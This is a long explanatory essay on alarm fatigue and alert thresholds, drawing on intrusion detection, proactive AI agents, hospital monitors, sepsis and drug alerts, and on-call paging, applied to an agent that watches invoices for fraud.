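*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the same figures for a medical test, then applies the reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. It imagines a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, wrongly flagging just 1 in 100,000 harmless records would mean that only about two-thirds of its alarms were real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2%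 would be real.

Catching more intrusions does surprisingly little to make alarms more reliable. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. When problems are this rare, a designer who wants people to believe the alarms should first reduce false alarms from harmless events.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. He inferred from research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants that most operators would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect, but 99% of the alerts from the agent in the example are false, which is far above that level.

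The threshold rule is sound for a single call, but it can't simply be applied 101 times with the same *a* and *h*, because nobody treats the hundredth call of the day like the first. If the frauds have the same stakes as the forged invoice, each flagged event is about twelve times over the threshold for a call, so under the rule the agent should make all 101 calls. They would cost $1,010 a day in attention and, with *h* at 0.6, avert nearly $12,000 in losses. If *h* fell below about 5%, the calls would cost more than they saved, even if each one still took only $10 worth of attention.

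A second check before each alert, as accurate as the first but with unrelated mistakes, would cut the 101 flags to about two, one of them real. Running the same model on the same invoice again will probably repeat some of the first run's mistakes, so the second check needs new information, such as earlier letters from the supplier. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as another option between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

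### A gate built on costs

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an agent that decides by costs and saves its careful reasoning for close cases. For each event, it estimates the probability *n* that the user needs help and, separately, the probability that the user would accept an offer. It speaks if the second probability is at least

*F* / (*F* + *nM*),

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missed help. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, an agent that is 90% sure of the need will speak when acceptance is at least 36% likely. If it is only 20% sure of the need, it requires 71%.

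The two estimates do different work, because people sometimes accept help that comes at a bad time. When the agent used only its estimate of acceptance, 62.5% of its suggestions were false alarms. The estimate of need alone brought this down to 29.1%, and the two together to 22.9%. (These figures are shares of the suggestions made, not of the harmless events.)

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples from a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 clips from ProactiveBench of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each suggestion was wanted. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

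| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 98.1% | 64.6% |
| Earlier agent trained for this task (Qwen2-7B-Proactive) | 49.8% | 100% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B before PRISM training | 73.3% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 72.4% | 98.1% | 83.3% |
| PRISM | 77.1% | 98.9% | 86.6% |

PRISM's 20-point gain over the earlier agent is large, but that agent had perfect recall and half its suggestions were unwanted. PRISM's gain over the teacher is only about 3 points, though it uses a much smaller model. Human judges found a similar gap, 84.9% against 82.1%. The general-purpose models in the comparison are well behind those of late 2026, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain from such a gate.

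PRISM makes a quick estimate first and reasons at length only if the result is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. In a separate comparison, quick estimates alone scored an F1 of 83.1%, reasoning at length on every case scored 86.8%, and, surprisingly, reasoning at length only near the threshold scored highest, at 88.2%. Margins of 0.05 and 0.15 both scored about 3 points lower than 0.1, so some of the advantage may be luck on a small test. The time saving is more convincing. The slowest 5% of responses took at least 196 milliseconds, compared with 312 when the agent always reasoned at length.

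In their appendix, Fu and colleagues state the rule backwards, so that greater need makes the agent less willing to speak. They used this version to calculate their summary measure of benefit against burden, so that measure is best ignored. They also tested only cost ratios between 1:4 and 1.2:1. In the invoice case, a needless call costs $10 and a missed one $12,000, a ratio of 1:1,200, which is far outside that range.

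A gate that depends on acceptance could also block a warning the owner needs but tends to dismiss. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for hard safety constraints to stop the gate from blocking critical security warnings.

### Whether the decision needs a language model

Every check a monitoring agent makes uses computing resources, even if the agent then stays silent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, cite a desktop program that checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. They built a much smaller model to do the checking. It represents a person's activity as a network linking events to the files, applications and web pages involved, and uses this network to predict whether to call a language model and which items to give it.

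The small model scored an event that called for help higher than one that didn't about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best language model tested in this role reached 67%. The small model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 for the faster of two language models that gave a direct yes or no.

So a first pass over events doesn't seem to need a language model. But the language models tested in this role had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far fewer than the largest current models. A stronger model might well judge better, though each check would cost more.

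The complete system raised F1 by an average of 16.7 points across the 14 language models that wrote the suggestions. Choosing what to show the language model apparently mattered more than choosing when to wake it. When Liu and colleagues removed the wake-up decision and kept everything else, F1 fell by only 3.2 points, whereas replacing the chosen items with random ones lowered it by 8.6.

About 24% of the test events called for help, so the study is weak evidence about problems as rare as fraud. If one event in 10,000 were fraud, a model that ranks pairs correctly 74% of the time couldn't decide alone when to phone someone, but it might still be useful as a first filter. With little compute, a network of this kind could pick out a known supplier linked to a new account number, and a larger model could then read the correspondence.

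### When nobody knows the costs

The $10 for a phone call at 2 a.m. was a guess, and an owner asked to price the call would be guessing too. Horvitz avoided the problem by letting LookOut's users set the thresholds directly if they preferred. Any threshold implies a set of costs, but users don't have to state them. The invoice agent's owner could more easily say how likely a $20,000 loss must be before they would want to be woken. An owner who says 1 in 50 is in effect valuing an undisturbed night at $240, so $10 was much too low for them.

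Unknown costs make a hold harder to justify than a call. The threshold for a call is at most 2% whether the call costs $10 or $240, and an invoice with new bank details from an unfamiliar address would presumably justify a call either way. The threshold for a hold depends heavily on *D*, the damage if the invoice is genuine. If the supplier reacts to a late payment by withholding a delivery worth $5,000 to the firm, the threshold rises from 6.5% to 42%. Even a 10% chance of that reaction raises it to about 12%. An agent that sees only mail and payments may not know how the supplier would react, which is a reason to call first even when it has permission to hold.

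### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, so about 5% of the events it rates at 5% turn out to be real problems. Fu and colleagues tried several thresholds on an uncalibrated model. A cut-off of 0.5 gave an F1 of 80.7%, compared with 46.8% for a threshold calculated from the costs alone and 70.3% for one that also used the estimated need. A designer who puts a model's raw confidence into the formula can therefore do worse than one who ignores the costs.

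Calibration on separate data helps but leaves large errors. In PRISM, it reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance. For Liu and colleagues' small model, the gap fell from about 34 points to 23. The invoice agent has to distinguish 0.08% from 6.5%, and errors this large would hide that difference.

Training data can cause the error. To train their language models to make the wake-up decision, Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of events that did and did not call for help. Suppose a fraud detector learns from a similar mix and rates an invoice 90% likely to be forged. If only 1 in 10,000 real events is a fraud, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.09%, which barely justifies a phone call and is far too low to justify a hold.

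An agent doesn't need exact probabilities if it ranks events well. Its developer can sort past events by score, count how many were real problems at each level, and use those counts to set the cut-off for alerts. This takes a lot of data, because if 1 in 1,000 events is fraud, 10,000 events will include only about ten frauds. A small firm will never have enough, but a company that supplies agents to thousands of firms might.

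The counts are also likely to be incomplete. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent sees how people respond to its alerts, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether they needed help. People usually discover a forged invoice when the real supplier asks for its money, but many smaller misses are never discovered.

### When one alert affects the next

Suppose two banks merge and 30 suppliers change their account details overnight. An agent that treats each change separately makes 30 calls, all of them false alarms with the same cause. Horvitz and colleagues allow one alert to carry several messages, at a cost that rises with its complexity. They warn that adding up the value of the messages as if they were independent may overstate the alert's value, since messages that arrive together may be about the same thing. The owner would learn nearly everything from a single message that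 30 suppliers have new details, apparently because of a merger.

A false alarm can also make later alerts less effective. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a study of weather warnings, assumes that people comply less when the forecaster picks a lower threshold, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms. If owners behave the same way, whoever sets an agent's threshold also partly determines *h*.

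The effect on the invoice rule can be large. Suppose the firm expects one $20,000 fraud over the next year, and each false alarm lowers *h* by 0.001 for that year. A needless call then costs $20 in future protection on top of the $10 in attention, and the threshold for calling rises from 0.08% to about 0.25%. Tang and colleagues get a similar result by giving the agent a budget for interruptions over time, which works like an extra penalty on each one. The right penalty depends on how quickly people stop responding. If each false alarm lowered *h* by 0.01, the agent should call only if the chance of fraud was above about 1.7%.

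## What hospital alarms and warning scores show

Hospitals have the most evidence on how quickly people stop responding to alarms. A bedside monitor tracks readings such as heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one crosses a limit. It is in much the same situation as a monitoring agent, because real emergencies are rare among the events it watches and the nurse it alerts is usually busy with something else.

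In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a prestigious American medical centre. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators, quoted in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action.

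### How many alarms need no action

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that about 72% to 99% of intensive-care alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews. The range in the earlier studies means that anywhere from one alarm in a hundred to more than one in four needed a response.

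Hospital units have different patients and equipment, and researchers also count different things. Some alarms are false, for example because a patient brushing their teeth has disturbed the signal. Others are true but trivial, or serious but already known to the staff. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes 2,942 alarms, of which 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and clinically relevant.

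*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an older count of 2,176 alarms from a children's intensive care unit. Of these, 68% were false and 5% led to a change in treatment. Staff had set off the other 26% while handling the patient. A nurse who has just moved a sensor learns nothing from the alarm that follows. If these staff-triggered alarms count as useless, the useless share rises from 68% to more than 94%.

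*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) avoids the word "false" for this reason. It calls an alarm valid if it correctly describes the patient's physical state, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In the intensive care unit of a children's hospital, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. Among heart rate alarms, 95% were valid and 1% were actionable.

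Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for a month, more than 2.5 million in all. Only about 15% made a sound. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Many other alarms came from patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding an alarm for atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops.

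The developer of an AI agent also has to decide whether to count correct reports or only useful ones. If an agent reports a supplier's new account number on each of the next five invoices, all five reports are correct, but only the first is useful.

### Whether more alarms mean slower responses

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, often because of a loose sensor. The other 56,050 concerned the patient's condition. On average, the two larger departments each had an alarm every 30 seconds, and the rural one had an alarm every two minutes.

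Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. A quarter of the low-severity alarms went unconfirmed for nearly 15 minutes or longer. The median delay for high-severity alarms rose by 1 second for every 128 additional alarms per hour, and the median delay for low-severity alarms rose by 1 second for every 4.8.

Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 an hour in the afternoon. If the relationship between alarm load and response time holds over that range, 250 extra alarms an hour would add about 2 seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to a mild one. The 2-second delay hardly matters, and the 52-second delay, though about 40% of the usual delay, applies to problems that can generally wait. Staff under a heavy load seem to keep answering the most urgent alarms promptly and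 let the rest wait, which is arguably what they should do.

The fatigue effect looks weak here, but the study may understate it because it compares busy hours with quieter ones in departments that are always noisy. It can't show how the same nurses would respond after a year with few alarms. On the other hand, staff have less time in busy hours, so some of the delay would exist without any fatigue. Confirming an alarm only means acknowledging it on the monitor, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true or whether any delay harmed a patient.

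Their interviews with 20 staff suggest another cause of delay, one that reducing false alarms would not fix. Nearly everyone thought the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one physician said that when the nurse is away, the others may each think an alarm is someone else's problem.

Bonafide and colleagues found a much larger effect. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how long each took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

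| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | General ward: half answered within | General ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 useless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the general ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest tenth of responses went from taking at least 25 minutes to taking over an hour. The ward pattern may be more dangerous because it would not show up in an average.

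The numbers are small, with only 27 alarms in the worst intensive-care group, and Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. Some of the apparent fatigue could also be sensible learning about one patient, since a nurse who has checked the same restless infant five times may have good reason to wait before checking again.

A later study led by Bonafide supports this reading. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, only 50 of 11,745 alarms on a children's ward were actionable, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes. But Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about a minute. Nurses who had previously answered an alarm that needed intervention were also among the quickest to respond. Evidently, nurses still distinguish between alarms after hearing thousands that needed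 no action.

False alarms don't always slow people down. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false warnings did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later. They often acted before the warning came, because they were watching the traffic themselves. Their alerts were also far more reliable than those on the children's ward. The invoice agent's owner is more like a nurse out of the room than a controller, because the owner isn't looking at the payments when the phone rings.

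Nurses report more fatigue in surveys than the timings alone would suggest. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) cites one source in which 93% of nurses said that fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) found moderate to high fatigue among German nurses and no significant difference by experience, though only six of the nurses in that comparison had worked in intensive care for a year or less. Surveys like these show that alarms wear nurses out, which matters in itself, but they are weak evidence of how many true alarms go unanswered.

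### Trust in alarms and trust in silence

People can trust a monitoring system in two ways. Compliance means acting when it raises an alarm, and reliance means doing other work while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 48 of the 80 trials.

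When a true alarm sounded, students whose alarm often missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm. Students who had experienced false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm. That was slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds to spot a failure.

Misses reduced reliance, as expected. Students with the miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they had to keep watching the gauge and their steering suffered. Unexpectedly, false alarms hurt steering too, even while the alarm was silent. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its silence always meant that nothing had failed, but the students kept checking the gauge anyway.

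Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may form a single opinion of whether a system is any good. If owners behave this way, an agent that raises too many false alarms loses much of its value even if it never misses anything, because its owner goes back to checking the payments by hand.

Students in the experiment saw after every trial whether they had been right, but in real monitoring an owner may not learn of a miss for weeks, if ever. Real misses therefore probably reduce reliance less than they should. Dixon and colleagues also conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. That was true of performance on these tasks, but it may not hold when a miss costs $20,000.

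Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how far compliance falls when some alarms are false. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The rest mostly answered every alarm or none.

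Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Matching also changes which agent is best. Suppose an owner can't tell which alerts are true and responds to a share of them equal to the agent's precision, *q*. If the agent's recall is *r*, the owner responds to a share *rq* of real problems. The invented agent in the first section had 90% recall and about 15% precision, so its owner would respond to about 14 of every 100 real problems. The owner of a stricter agent with 60% recall and 60% precision would respond to 36. The 14 is a rough guess because 15% precision is below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested.

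In other laboratory experiments, far fewer participants ignored alarms when they could check them against other data, although the benefit depended on how much other work they had.

### Fewer alarms, but not clearly healthier patients

The most direct way to reduce the alarm load is to fit the limits to the patient. Ferreira and colleagues describe a children's unit where changing the heart rate and breathing limits by about 15% removed up to 43% of the non-actionable alarms without compromising safety. On another unit, alarms became more frequent after staff tailored the limits, but this may be appropriate, since a frail patient may need tighter limits than the default. A meta-analysis that Ferreira and colleagues cite found that tailoring had only a small average effect on the number of alarms.

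A short delay before the alarm sounds can prevent many more false alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but staff would also have been alerted to every real emergency 30 seconds later. A delay of a few seconds can be enough to avoid an alarm when a sensor slips and recovers. Similarly, the invoice agent can wait for a second piece of evidence when the payment is still hours away.

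Having fewer alarms doesn't always reduce alarm fatigue among staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a heart and transplant unit that added a 10-second delay to its low-oxygen alarm and switched off many minor rhythm alarms. As the title indicates, the new settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

Better sensors address the cause of many alarms. For example, nurses can clean the skin before attaching electrodes and replace the electrodes daily. Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which measures like these, together with adjusted alarm limits, cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%. Since most of the Swedish alarms were technical, hospitals may gain more from improving sensors than from more advanced software.

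Software can also filter alarms after the monitor has raised them. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an earlier program that compared heart signals with blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7% of the false alarms for critical heart rhythms and none of the true ones, except for ventricular tachycardia, where it suppressed 9.4% of the true alarms. Those lost alarms may have been harmless, since many true episodes in Drew and colleagues' study were too short to treat, but the percentage doesn't show whether any of them were for a patient who needed a defibrillator.

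Other projects try to change how staff respond. For *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Turkish unit for 15 days. Response times fell by 15% to 23%, and the comparison units did not improve. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only one unit received the checklist, and several of the comparison units' averages are identical before and after to the decimal place, which is odd for two separate days of observation. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a staff manual raised the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively from 38.9% to 46.9%, still less than half.

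Making alarms easier to check seems more promising. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that helped nurses sort alarms. Median response time for actionable alarms fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. Nurses also responded faster to non-actionable alarms, and their time with patients did not fall.

It is much less clear whether any of this helped patients. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured patient outcomes, and warned against reading their results as proof of better safety. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*. The evidence they reviewed did not show that bundles of measures work better than single measures, and in one programme the modest reduction in noise had faded by the later follow-up.

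The number of alarms is a bad target by itself, because anyone can reduce it by turning alarms off. Bråberg and colleagues describe a case in which nobody turned a patient's alarms back on after an operation. The patient developed breathing problems that staff did not notice, and died.

### Warnings of sepsis and deterioration

Newer hospital software is designed to warn staff before a patient is obviously in danger. Much of it looks for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient's life, but the first signs of sepsis resemble those of many milder illnesses.

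*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher about 63% of the time, compared with at least 76% in Epic's own figures.

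Of nearly 7,000 flagged stays, only 183 involved sepsis that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics. By that measure, under 3% of the flags could have given anyone useful information. Precision would not show this, because it counts a warning as correct even when the patient is already on the right drug.

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, did much better. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of its use in five hospitals. TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as probable sepsis. The two studies identified sepsis in different ways, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A busy doctor also has some reason to open an alert that is right more than a third of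 the time.

A companion study, *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes After Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), compared sepsis patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with confirmed alerts, a relative reduction of about 19%.

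This doesn't show that TREWS saved those lives, because every patient in the comparison had an alert and the groups differed in how staff responded. Doctors may confirm alerts sooner when the symptoms are clear or the ward is calm, and either could improve a patient's chances. The adjustment can correct for these differences only if they are in the records.

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on their alerts in random order. The tool, which was cruder than Epic's, used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and it gave alerts for about 15% of patients. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts on, after adjustment. All the wards moved from no alerts to alerts during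 the Covid-19 pandemic, so the result depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of the alerts from other changes over time. It is still the best evidence here that an unrequested warning can save lives.

How a hospital delivers the warning may matter as much as the model. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a general deterioration score in 19 Californian hospitals. The alerts went to nurses at a remote centre instead of to the nurses at the bedside. The remote nurses had time to read the patient's record, and they contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if they thought it necessary. Mortality in the 30 days after an alert was about 16% lower than among similar patients in hospitals that had not yet started the programme. Unlike the Saudi wards, the hospitals did not join at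 random, and the study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the remote nurses.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy, a duplicate or a dangerous combination. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts, dismissing the warning and continuing with the order.

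A doctor can be right to override a drug-interaction alert, for example when the patient has safely taken the two drugs together for years. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) found that doctors overrode 73% of alerts, and that 60% of those overrides were appropriate. If those rates hold for all the alerts, about 29% of them were sound warnings that doctors wrongly dismissed. An override rate counts these together with the nuisance alerts. A developer who treats every dismissal as proof of a bad alert will therefore train an agent to withhold some warnings that people need.

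Repeating an alert seems to do more harm than long exposure to alerts in general. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a single patient visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert as the months passed. A monitoring agent with a reliable memory can avoid repeating its alerts.

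Ranking alerts by severity may help too. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that displayed serious and minor warnings differently with one that displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe warnings, but only because the software didn't let them override those.

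Blocking an order this way resembles holding a payment, and it can do harm for the same reasons. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, randomly assigned clinicians to usual practice or to a near-complete block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Clinicians who faced the block dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under usual practice, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

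### Agents that can explain and filter their own alerts

In Bonafide and colleagues' study, the text messages sent to nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse had to walk to the room to find out whether the alarm mattered. An AI agent can state the amount, both account numbers, the deadline and its reasons for suspicion, so the owner can often judge the alert from bed. The laboratory results on checking, and perhaps the smartwatch study, suggest that easier checking would weaken the cry-wolf effect. The ten-minute delays on a children's ward are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an owner would respond to a well-written alert.

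But an explanation only helps if the recipient can test it. The owner can compare two account numbers but can't tell at 2 a.m. whether the supplier has changed banks. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment went along with about a third of the false alarms, even with the gauge in front of them. A fluent but mistaken explanation might persuade more people than a beep does, but none of the hospital studies tested that.

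An agent can also do the work of Escobar and colleagues' remote nurses by reading the records before it decides whether to call, though it may not do this as well as an experienced nurse. It will filter out some true warnings, and the owner won't know to complain about those. Somebody needs to review a sample of what the agent dropped, as Drew and colleagues' nurses did with the alarms.

The arithmetic of rare events also applies to AI agents, however well they write their alerts. The findings on repeated and already known warnings should apply too, since they depend on what the recipient knows and not on how the system works. The Swedish staff's confusion over whose job it was to respond should also carry over, because if an agent sends the same alert to five colleagues, each may leave it to the others.

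The hospital figures are least useful for predicting how many alerts an owner will tolerate. Nurses in the larger Swedish departments had 17 or 18 alarms an hour and a professional duty to answer them. An owner might get only three alerts a week but has no such duty, and can mute the agent after the second false one. Alerts from a muted agent get no response, which is worse than any delay in the hospital studies.

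## How engineers and security teams decide what reaches a person

Automated alarms also wake engineers who run large websites. Unlike nurses, these engineers usually write their own alarm rules and can delete the ones that wake them unnecessarily. Security teams, who watch computer networks for break-ins, face far more alerts and have recently begun to use AI agents for some of the sorting.

### Unusual, harmful and urgent

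Much automated monitoring starts with anomaly detection, which means finding events that depart from a normal pattern. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, such as a $90,000 payment from a firm that never pays more than $20,000. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its circumstances, such as a heating bill in July that would be normal in January. A collective anomaly is a group of events that look normal individually but not together. For example, if a firm requires a second signature for anything over $1,000, an agent that checks each payment separately will miss twelve payments of $990 made within an hour.

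An unusual event may not be harmful or need a person's attention now. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the alerts at an American supercomputing centre. Millions came from security tests that the centre had ordered. Others came from real attacks that software had already blocked, so nobody needed to do anything. Harmful activity could also look ordinary, as in 7 of 11 successful attacks, where the intruder used an existing account. This was hard to detect because the centre's real users also log in from all over the world.

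The new bank details on the 2 a.m. invoice are unusual, but they are harmful only if the invoice is forged. The problem is urgent only because the payment goes out at 6 a.m. If the payment were due in three weeks, the alert could wait until morning, even if the invoice were definitely forged.

### Page, ticket or log

A page is an alert that tries to reach a particular person at once, usually by phone. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's book on keeping its services running, limits pages to urgent problems that already affect users or soon will. The person paged must be able to do something about the problem, and the response must require thought, since software should handle any problem that can be fixed without it. Google tells its engineers never to page anyone just because "something seems a bit weird", except for security checks on narrow parts of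 a system.

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* allows only two outputs besides an alert: a ticket, for a problem that a person must fix within days, and a log, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. Google's *On-Call* describes a similar scheme at the note-taking company Evernote. Engineers there handle the first class of event immediately and the second on the next business day, and the third only appears on dashboards and in similar places.

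A ticket works only if somebody has to close it. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay behind Google's chapter, Ewaschuk warns that teams soon learn to ignore alerts sent to a mailing list. People could easily come to ignore a personal agent's morning summary in the same way.

Ewaschuk also advises paging on symptoms, such as a website returning errors, rather than possible causes, such as a database server being down. If a spare server has taken over, no user has noticed. A rule based on symptoms also catches problems whose causes nobody thought of. He makes an exception for problems whose symptoms come too late, such as a storage quota that will run out within four hours. The forged invoice fits this exception because its symptom appears only once the money has gone.

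If people keep answering a page with "I looked, nothing was wrong", Ewaschuk would remove or demote it. He calls any alert that is right less than half the time broken, a figure that comes from his experience on call, not from an experiment. It is a sensible standard for frequent alerts about recoverable problems, because a website that is still failing in ten minutes will trigger another page. It is too strict for a rare alert about a loss that nobody can reverse, such as the $20,000 invoice payment, where the cost calculation justified a phone call at a 0.08% chance of fraud.

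Google's storage service Bigtable is an example of what happens without such discipline. Its performance target was based on average speed, which the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. This triggered so many pages and warning emails that engineers often missed the problems that did affect users. The team temporarily loosened the target, switched off the emails and used the time saved to fix the underlying faults. Google reports that the service improved faster as a result, but gives no figures.

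### A worked burn-rate alert

Engineers have a reliability target that they can loosen. Suppose they promise that 99.9% of a service's requests will succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% can fail, and this allowance is called the error budget. A simple rule would page someone whenever 0.1% of requests failed over ten minutes. But ten minutes at that rate use only about 0.02% of the month's error budget, so an engineer could receive 144 pages a day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

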